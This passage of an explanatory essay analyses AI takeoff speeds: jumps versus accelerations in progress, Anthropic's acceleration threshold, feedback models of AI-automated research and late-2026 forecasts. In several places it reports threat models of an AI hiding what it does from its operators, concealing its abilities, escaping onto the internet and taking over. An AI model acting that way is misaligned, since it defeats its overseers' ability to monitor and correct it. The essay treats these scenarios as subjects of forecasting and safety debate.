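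If a milestone is two years away at the old rate of progress, a one-year jump and a doubling of the rate would both bring it to one year away, and the doubling would reach anything further off sooner. If progress becomes only 1.2 times as fast, the break-even distance is six years. For a jump of J years, this distance can never be less than J, because the jump immediately passes any milestone within J years. If progress becomes m times as fast, the acceleration must also last at least J/(m − 1) years to catch up with the jump.

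| Distance of the milestone at the old rate | Distance after a one-year jump | Distance after the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | reached at once | 6 months |
| 2 years | 1 year | 1 year |
| 4 years | 3 years | 2 years |
| 6 years | 5 years | 3 years |
| 10 years | 9 years | 5 years |

Anthropic's recent models give a rough idea of the size of both effects. Claude Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the company's earlier trend, and METR estimates that progress at Anthropic is now about 1.9 times as fast as before. If both figures are right and the faster rate lasts, it matters more than the jump for any milestone that was more than about 11 months away.

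The time between milestones may matter more than their dates. A jump shortens only the interval in which it happens. In the table, the last two milestones before the ten-year mark are two years apart both at the old rate and after the jump, but only one year apart after the rate doubles. If a regulator needs 18 months after the first of them to write rules for the second, the rules are ready six months early with the jump but six months late with the doubled rate.

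AI might also speed up safety research. If it did so by the same factor, researchers would get as much done between milestones as before, but in half the time. Legislation, court decisions, and the construction of secure buildings probably wouldn't speed up that much.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a year during takeoff is worth more than a year before it, so it could make sense to give up time before takeoff to gain time during it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything people can.) On that view, a jump before takeoff shortens only the less valuable period, while a lasting acceleration shortens both.

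### Fast change without a jump

The best-known argument that takeoff will be an acceleration comes from the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he expects a continuous acceleration rather than a breakthrough within a small group. He proposes calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

The word "slow" is misleading in Christiano's "slow takeoff", which involves a series of very large increases in the growth rate. World output grows by around 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. In the first stage of a slow takeoff, output would double in four years, which requires growth of 19% a year. Measured in doublings, that is about six times as fast as today. In the second stage, output would double in one year, which is four times as fast again.

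The reasoning is that before anybody builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one. That AI would already transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast as under the better one. Takeoff would therefore begin in a world that weaker AI had changed a great deal.

Other forecasts of continuous progress predict equally fast change. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* reports Tom Davidson's prediction that AI will go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. A society that needs five years to retrain its workers or agree on a treaty would not finish in time, even though progress was continuous.

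However, world output may be the wrong thing to measure. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that the decisive events could happen before economic growth speeds up. The test is also awkward to apply to old output figures. Kokotajlo tried it on economic history for AI Impacts and found a borderline case in the 300 years after 1300, when output doubled. Output had not doubled in the 1,200 years before that, partly because it fell between 1100 and 1300. The case technically doesn't count as a fast takeoff, because output had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200.

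### Abrupt effects from gradual improvement

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, expects a much more abrupt takeoff. He and Christiano argued about it in 2021, when Yudkowsky went through *Takeoff speeds* passage by passage. In Yudkowsky's main scenario, the economy keeps growing at about 5% a year until AI kills everyone within seconds.

Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse AI will come before the dangerous one, but denies that its effect will be almost as large. Similarly, a nuclear reactor that was almost good enough came an hour before the first one to sustain a chain reaction. An AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing from its operators would have reason to do nothing suspicious, while one that could hide everything could act. A small gain in ability would then cause a very large change in behaviour.

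Regulation and other human delays could also limit AI's effect on the economy. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval and manufacturing take months. AI could become much better at such tasks without raising world output, until it was capable enough to get around the delays.

Yudkowsky's main historical evidence is human evolution. Chimpanzees share most of people's brain machinery but have far less than a tenth of their effect on the world. Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers are trying to make AI useful, and that measures people deliberately improve tend to improve smoothly. Yudkowsky considers this an argument from ignorance. He argues that fairly few genetic changes separate people from chimpanzees, yet the human brain, which evolved for tasks such as making stone axes, turned out to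 be general enough to build nuclear plants. He concludes that some small design changes must bring very large gains in ability, and that AI developers might find one.

The evidence from AI so far is closer to Christiano's picture. The jumps that came with the first reasoning models and with Mythos Preview were each worth less than a year of progress, which is small compared with the jumps in aircraft or explosives. But Yudkowsky's argument is about thresholds that AI has not yet reached, and smooth progress below a threshold is weak evidence about what happens above it. Past speeds for delivering weapons across the Atlantic likewise gave no indication that the missile was coming, although rockets had been improving steadily.

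Even if Yudkowsky is right about thresholds, the growth rate matters because it determines how soon AI reaches them. The dispute is mainly about how much people will notice beforehand.

### The world economy's changes of pace

The economist Robin Hanson offers a historical reason to take changes in growth rate seriously. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, treats two million years of world output as three periods of steady growth, each more than a hundred times as fast as the one before:

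| Mode | Time for world output to double | When it became dominant | Growth rate ÷ previous rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | – |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 246 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144 |

A one-time jump in output would matter less than changes in the growth rate this large. A 32-fold gain, or five doublings, would have taken about 4,500 years at the farming rate but takes 32 years at the industrial rate in the table.

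The 2020 date for industry looks odd because the model makes that transition very gradual. When Hanson was writing, output was doubling about every 15 years, and the model predicted that the doubling time would fall to 6.3 years. But at 3% growth, output takes 23 years to double, so the economy has not been moving towards the predicted rate.

Hanson calculates that if the next change is like the earlier ones, world output will eventually double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. This narrow range depends on the choice of curve. Hanson also fitted a sum of four exponentials, which has the same number of parameters and an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. Extrapolating that curve gives a doubling time of anywhere from under three weeks to four years.

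The early data are also thin. Only two of the 54 points in Hanson's series are from before 10,000 BC: about ten thousand people two million years ago, and about half a million some time between 1 million and 500,000 BC. Both are population estimates, converted to output on the assumption that people lived near subsistence. The growth rate for the whole hunting era therefore rests on little more than a few guesses. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson later called the data for the forager and early farming eras "pretty poor", but he still predicted that within a century or so the economy will take less than five years to switch to doubling every month or faster.

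A smooth acceleration might fit just as well. In the discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, David Roodman describes a model in which the growth rate g depends on the level of output y:

g = s × y^B

Here s and B are constants. Growth is exponential if B is 0 and keeps accelerating if B is above 0. Roodman estimates that B has been about 0.55 since 10,000 BC. When fitted only to data up to 1700, the model gives a probability of about 0.1 that output in 1820 would be as far from its forecast as it was. That is weak evidence for a distinct change of pace around the Industrial Revolution, and Roodman finds it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes. But Roodman objects that Hanson never specified what kind of random error the data contain, so nobody can say how much better one curve fits than another.

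Ben Garfinkel, whose paper started the discussion, suspects that growth before modern times was too messy to fit any simple curve. Farming and industry did clearly speed up growth, but two accelerations are far too few to predict the size of a third.

Hanson's model suggests that if a new kind of growth starts in a small part of the economy, it will be visible there long before it affects the total. For example, the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. Christiano expects something similar from AI. If an automated sector doubled every one to two years, it would add about five percentage points to total growth once it made up a tenth of the economy, and about ten points one or two years after that.

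### Why a jump may matter more

An acceleration leaves the level of AI capability unchanged at first. A month after progress doubles in speed, AI is only one month ahead of where it would have been. A jump takes effect immediately, which matters if safeguards are not ready. Suppose that a dangerous ability is two years away at the old rate and that safeguards against it will take 18 months. A two-year jump would bring the ability immediately, leaving people unprotected for 18 months. A doubled rate would bring it after one year, which would give people a year to notice the problem and leave them unprotected for six months.

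That year helps only if somebody notices the acceleration. A jump is obvious once somebody tests the new model, while an acceleration can take years to confirm in noisy data. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* suggests that people might examine a single dangerous step more carefully than a long series of small ones. Its examples are the first atomic bomb, which some physicists feared might ignite the atmosphere, and the particle collider at CERN. Both projects went ahead, so the examples are not very reassuring. They also show people assessing a sudden danger they could see coming, which is not possible with an unexpected jump.

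A jump may also give one developer a decisive lead. If a company gains J years of progress at once, its rivals are J years behind until they copy the advance or find their own. An acceleration confined to one company could do the same more slowly. At 1.9 times the old rate, a company gains 0.9 years of progress per year on a rival that has not sped up, so it would match the lead from a five-month jump in under six months. But the rival would have that time to respond, and a government could use it to intervene.

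The strongest reason to worry about jumps is that one might start an acceleration. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, a company uses an AI to build better AIs and gets a much better version than it expected. The new version improves itself further, hides its abilities and continues its work elsewhere on the internet. If a jump of J years also makes progress m times as fast, a milestone L years away at the old rate arrives after (L − J)/m years. With a one-year jump and a doubled rate, a milestone four years away arrives in 1.5 years, compared with three years for the jump alone and two for the acceleration alone. In that case, much of the later speed would be due to the jump.

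*On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (Garfinkel, 2020) separates the hypothesis that AGI will emerge suddenly from the hypothesis that explosive progress will follow. AI could arrive gradually and then improve explosively, or arrive suddenly and then improve at an ordinary pace.

Large jumps are also rare. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* leaves the question open, but finds no convincing argument that AI is more likely to have one than other technologies. A modest acceleration is therefore a more likely problem than a jump, though a jump could still be more dangerous. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* also treats a discontinuous takeoff as less safe than a slow, continuous one.

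### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

AI safety policy used to be mostly about what a model could do, but some of it is now about how fast models improve. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports a pilot survey of eight experts and ten forecasters with strong track records on how likely AI progress was to become more than three times as fast after AI matched top human researchers. At three times the old rate, milestones that would have been two years apart would come eight months apart.

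Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, contains both kinds of test. The company's threshold for automated AI research can be met in either of two ways:

- Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automated research.

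The first tests the level and the second tests the growth rate. The first alone could miss a substantial speedup in research before AI fully automates it, a possibility that METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking.

Dramatic acceleration means that Anthropic observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would previously have made in two. The earlier rate is the fastest Anthropic has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Automation, as opposed to more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

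In the policy's example of a doubling, a company normally triples both its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At twice the rate, the gain would be 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to double the rate of progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025, a far larger increase than in the overall rate of progress.

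A one-time jump could pass the numerical part of this test. If a company gained a year's progress from one unusually good model and otherwise continued at its old pace, it would make two years' progress in that year. The policy requires the old rate to have lasted three generations, but it doesn't require the new rate to last that long. Only the last condition, that continuing the trend should bring more acceleration, would clearly rule out such a jump, and whether that condition is met is a matter of judgement.

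On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces how the company's wording had changed over the previous two weeks. In the first version, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred. In results dated the day before the announcement, Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not itself meet the threshold.

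Outsiders disagreed about how late the decision was. On 6 November, Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR had considered this plausible even for the July models, but Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned against it.

A company has good reason to act on expectations, because it can test a model's ability as soon as the model is trained but needs several models to measure a growth rate. By the time their scores show that growth has sped up, the research behind them is finished and faster research is under way. But outsiders can check a measurement more easily than a forecast. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

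Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to slow down. The company plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans more ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and outside reviews of its risk reports. Anthropic recommends much stronger protection across the industry, including against theft by states and misuse by a company's own chief executive, but it does not commit to meeting that standard alone.

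Anthropic does promise in the policy to delay development and deployment if it has crossed the threshold or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The promise is therefore most useful against a jump by one company, and would do little to slow an acceleration that several companies shared.

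## What decides whether an acceleration of AI research fades, lasts or compounds?

When AI does AI research, better AI gets more research done, which makes the next AI better still. But research also gets harder as the easiest ideas run out. If the feedback from better AI is stronger than this growing difficulty, an acceleration compounds. If it is weaker, the acceleration can last while companies keep adding chips and staff at a steady rate, but it fades when they stop.

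### The feedback equation

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A halves the computing power needed for the same result. A simple model of its progress is

growth rate of A = k × R^p × A^(−q)

where R is research effort, p is the returns to that effort, q is the rate at which progress gets harder, and k is a constant. (Jones's equation for research in other fields is the version with p = 1 and q = 1 − φ.) If p is 0.6, doubling research effort raises the growth rate by 52%. If q is 0.4, doubling A lowers it by 24%.

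If AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. R then grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(p − q). With p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 15%. With p = 0.4 and q = 0.6, each doubling lowers it by about 13%.

The table starts when AI has raised software progress from one doubling a year to two. The number of chips stays fixed.

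| Doublings since then | p = 0.6, q = 0.4 | p = q | p = 0.4, q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | after 1.8 years, at 4 a year | after 2.5 years, at 2 a year | after 3.6 years, at 1 a year |
| 10 | after 2.7 years, at 8 a year | after 5 years, at 2 a year | after 10.8 years, at 0.5 a year |
| 20 | after 3.4 years, at 32 a year | after 10 years, at 2 a year | after 54 years, at 0.13 a year |

In the last column, the acceleration fades, and software returns to its old growth rate after 3.6 years, only 1.4 doublings ahead of its old trend. In the first column, the acceleration compounds, and A would become infinite after 3.6 years. That is impossible, so p or q would have to change before then. After only one year, though, software has doubled 2.3 times in the compounding case and 1.8 times in the fading case, a difference that noisy data could easily hide.

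Companies also keep buying chips and hiring people. If this adds s doublings a year to research effort, software progress without AI researchers settles at (p/q)s doublings a year. With AI researchers, it settles at ps/(q − p), provided p is less than q. For p = 0.4 and q = 0.6, the rate rises from 0.67s to 2s, so progress becomes three times as fast. Feedback too weak to compound can therefore still cause a lasting rise in the growth rate, but only while the other inputs keep growing.

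### What counts as recursive self-improvement

People often call this feedback recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about how strong it has to be to qualify. Whitfill and Cunningham found that some, including Elon Musk, use the term for any feedback from AI to its own improvement. Others reserve it for faster-than-exponential growth, or for improvement without any human help.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid the term and separate four ideas:

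- a feedback loop, which most technologies have
- automatable research, meaning that AI can make improvements as well as human researchers can, at the same cost
- a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs
- an intelligence explosion, in which ability becomes infinite in a finite time

AI could fully automate research without causing a self-sustaining acceleration, which in the feedback equation requires p to be greater than q. By contrast, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion.

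### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues' condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is a product of three numbers:

returns to research × extra research effort per unit of ability × extra ability per unit of software efficiency > 1

The first number is p/q. If effort rises in proportion to software efficiency, as in the example above, the other two multiply to 1, so the condition becomes p > q.

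They use about 1 for the first number because software efficiency and research effort had each been roughly tripling every year. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), where doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Those 4.5 points would also have to double research effort, so each point would have to raise it by about 15%.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, when the evidence did not clearly show that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later estimated a fourfold speed-up, which works out to about 9% per point over those 16 points. At that rate, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by only 48%.

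The fourfold figure is probably too high, which makes the feedback look stronger than it is. But Cunningham and colleagues think that each point now adds more than it used to, which an average over a year and a half doesn't show. The result also depends heavily on how fast software improves. One of the estimates they list, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, is tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort had still only tripled, that rate would lower the threshold to about 7%, and the same 9% would be above it.

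Money can add to the feedback, because better AI brings in revenue and investment that pay for more chips. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026) derive the general rule for networks of such loops in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, and Cunningham and colleagues apply it. The strengths of the loops add up, so if the software loop has a strength of 0.6, loops through spending on chips and data need to supply only another 0.4 to bring the total to 1. Growth could accelerate through spending alone if better AI raised output enough, though Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly.

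### Delays and shrinking headroom

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the same balance with a reproduction number, like the one for epidemics:

reproduction number = gain in research productivity × share of the gain passed on / rate at which progress gets harder

When this number is above 1, the effect of a small improvement grows from one generation of AI to the next. In the feedback equation, the number is p/q if the whole gain is passed on. That is 1.5 in the compounding case and 0.67 in the fading one. But if a third of the gain is lost in testing, training and deployment, the 1.5 falls to 1 and the acceleration no longer compounds.

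Burtsev also includes the time it takes to turn an improvement into a better research tool. However much research a company does, the effect of an improvement can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each development cycle. If that number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the effect can grow at most 2.25-fold a year.

Progress gets steeply harder in this model as AI approaches the limit of what current methods can achieve. That makes compounding temporary unless somebody finds new methods. Burtsev works through several scenarios, which differ only in how much better AI helps research:

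| Highest reproduction number | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 24 | 72 |
| 0.18 | 21 | 53 |
| 1.06 | 13 | 12 |
| 2.1 | 8 | 3 |
| 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The third scenario barely crosses the threshold of 1 and falls below it again well before AGI, yet the later transition takes 12 years instead of 72. Crossing 1 is therefore a less abrupt change than it sounds. The dates themselves mean little, because Burtsev took the 24 years from expert surveys and placed AGI halfway to the assumed limit for illustration.

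Measuring one company may also miss feedback between companies. If two laboratories each have an internal reproduction number of 0.7, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's advances, the pair has a reproduction number of 1.1. Burtsev points out that progress can compound in such a group even if it could not in any member alone.

### Can AI researchers make up for scarce chips?

The compounding case assumes that ten times as many AI researchers do ten times as much research. But they also need chips for experiments, and the number of chips does not rise when software improves. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, study how easily laboratories can replace experiments with thinking. They measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is high if researchers can make up for missing chips by choosing and designing experiments better.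 In the notation of the feedback equation, with the number of chips fixed, their conditions for explosive growth are:

| Elasticity of substitution | Software progress compounds if |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | p > q |
| σ equal to 1 | p × labour's share of research > q |
| σ below 1 | q < 0, so that progress gets easier as software improves |

In the compounding case, p = 0.6 and q = 0.4. If σ is 1 and labour counts for half of research, p is effectively halved to 0.3. This is less than q, so each doubling of A lowers the growth rate by 7%.

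To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over that time, and the laboratories used much more of it per employee. The estimate comes from the equation

ln(research compute / staff) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

which gives σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On this estimate, AI researchers could largely make up for scarce chips.

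In a second version, Whitfill and Wu count experiments instead of raw computing power. Because larger models need larger experiments, they divide research compute by the compute used for training. They estimate σ = −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is consistent with zero, which would mean extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

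The data are not good enough to show which version is right. Laboratories rarely publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. Using the wrong ratio would affect the two estimates only if the true ratio changed over the years. The first estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line.

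Chips may limit progress in another way, because some software improvements work best in large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that software for training improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If training runs stopped growing, AI researchers might keep finding better algorithms but gain little from them.

AI may also be able to improve only part of the software. If two stages of training each use half the computing power and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the whole process becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Further improvements to that stage can't make the whole process more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", which lasts until AI can also help with the other stage.

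### Spending cannot outgrow the economy for long

An acceleration that depends on fast-growing inputs ends when those inputs stop growing fast. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, while the world economy produces a little over $100 trillion a year. If that spending doubled every year and world output grew by 3%, it would equal a tenth of world output in under four years and all of it in about seven.

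Well before then, spending would have to slow to roughly the growth rate of the economy. Training compute for frontier language models now grows by about 2.3 doublings a year. If spending grew by only 3% a year and chips improved at the 0.43 doublings a year that Epoch AI estimates, training compute would grow by about 0.5 doublings a year. In the feedback equation with p below q, the long-run rate of software progress is proportional to the growth rate of outside inputs. If growth in all of those inputs slowed as much as growth in training compute, software progress would eventually slow by about four-fifths.

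AI could postpone this limit by making the economy grow faster, but only if it becomes useful well beyond AI research. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress may at first speed up mainly on tasks whose results are easy to check, such as optimising algorithms. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Investors can fund growth before such effects appear, as they do now, but not indefinitely.

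Some inputs are growing at rates that cannot last. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it could grow 100-fold again only if it was still at most 1% after that increase. Construction also limits growth, but more slowly. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

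### The chance of a threefold acceleration

In METR's pilot survey of August 2025, experts and skilled forecasters known as superforecasters estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines growth in computing power with improvements in software. Such an acceleration would be much larger than the roughly twofold one later measured at Anthropic. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

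METR also asked how the answers would change if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' median barely changed, at 20.5%. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the surveyed experts considered a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters were still much more sceptical.

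The two groups disagreed far more about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. These medians could easily shift, because there were 18 participants and some of their estimates differed by several orders of magnitude. They are also more than a year old.

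### Forecasts from November 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic prompted much more dramatic forecasts. On 6 November, Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

Cotra argues that a doubling of AI progress could compound because AI would already have to be speeding researchers up a great deal to cause it. Training compute also contributes to progress, so software has to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If research depends equally on labour and experiments, researchers have to work four to nine times as fast to achieve that. Faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate to the roughly tenfold speed-up mentioned earlier. If better AI keeps speeding researchers up, progress could accelerate again very soon.

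But AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold progress at twice its old rate. Before the acceleration, on Cunningham and colleagues' figures, research effort and software efficiency each tripled every year. Doubling that rate means improving software ninefold a year, which would take ninefold growth in effort, so AI would have to supply an extra tripling every year. The speed-up reported by Anthropic's staff tripled in about half a year. If labour is half of research, that raises total effort about 1.7-fold in half a year, or threefold in a year. Taken at face value, this growth is just enough to sustain the faster rate, but not to make it compound. The figures are too rough to rule out either a slowdown or a further acceleration.

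The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its forecasts on 10 November. Lifland and colleagues all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than a team of the world's best human ones. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They used several methods:

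| Method | Superhuman AI researcher | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Extend AI's recent gains in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 | The faster pace lasts |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report exponentially | mid-2028 | The self-reports are accurate |
| Extend the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | late 2027 | Automation keeps spreading at its recent pace |
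| Extend the speed-up gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 | Each point adds more than the last |
| Use the group's full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | Automation speeds up progress further |

The first three methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, and two of them still give 2027. A lasting increase in the growth rate would therefore be enough for most of this forecast, at least up to the first milestone. Compounding matters more after that, when AI systems would be doing the research that improves AI.

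The earliest date, in February, is also the least secure, because it comes from the few model runs in which AI sped up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the probability of that at under 4%. When Lifland and colleagues also required the model to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the predicted date moved later. They call their analysis of why the model went wrong very preliminary.

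All these forecasts rely heavily on METR's estimate of how much of the acceleration AI caused, and the main evidence for that estimate is redacted. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is some evidence against an early fade, but a limit may not be visible until a company reaches it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. The past data are noisy, and small differences in how fast progress accelerates shift the date greatly. Mowshowitz also reports that Paul Christiano, who argued in 2018 for a continuous takeoff, now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months.

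The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disputes that a chart of automated tasks at Anthropic is a sign of an approaching intelligence explosion. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need people, and they release software only moderately faster. He expects AI to take over whatever people can specify as a task, while people keep the essential but hard-to-define work in between. If he is right, research effort will not grow in proportion to software efficiency, and the feedback will be weaker than in the compounding case.

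Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the AI Futures forecasts, debated the question later that month. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Both agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different, and that either was high enough to require a serious plan.
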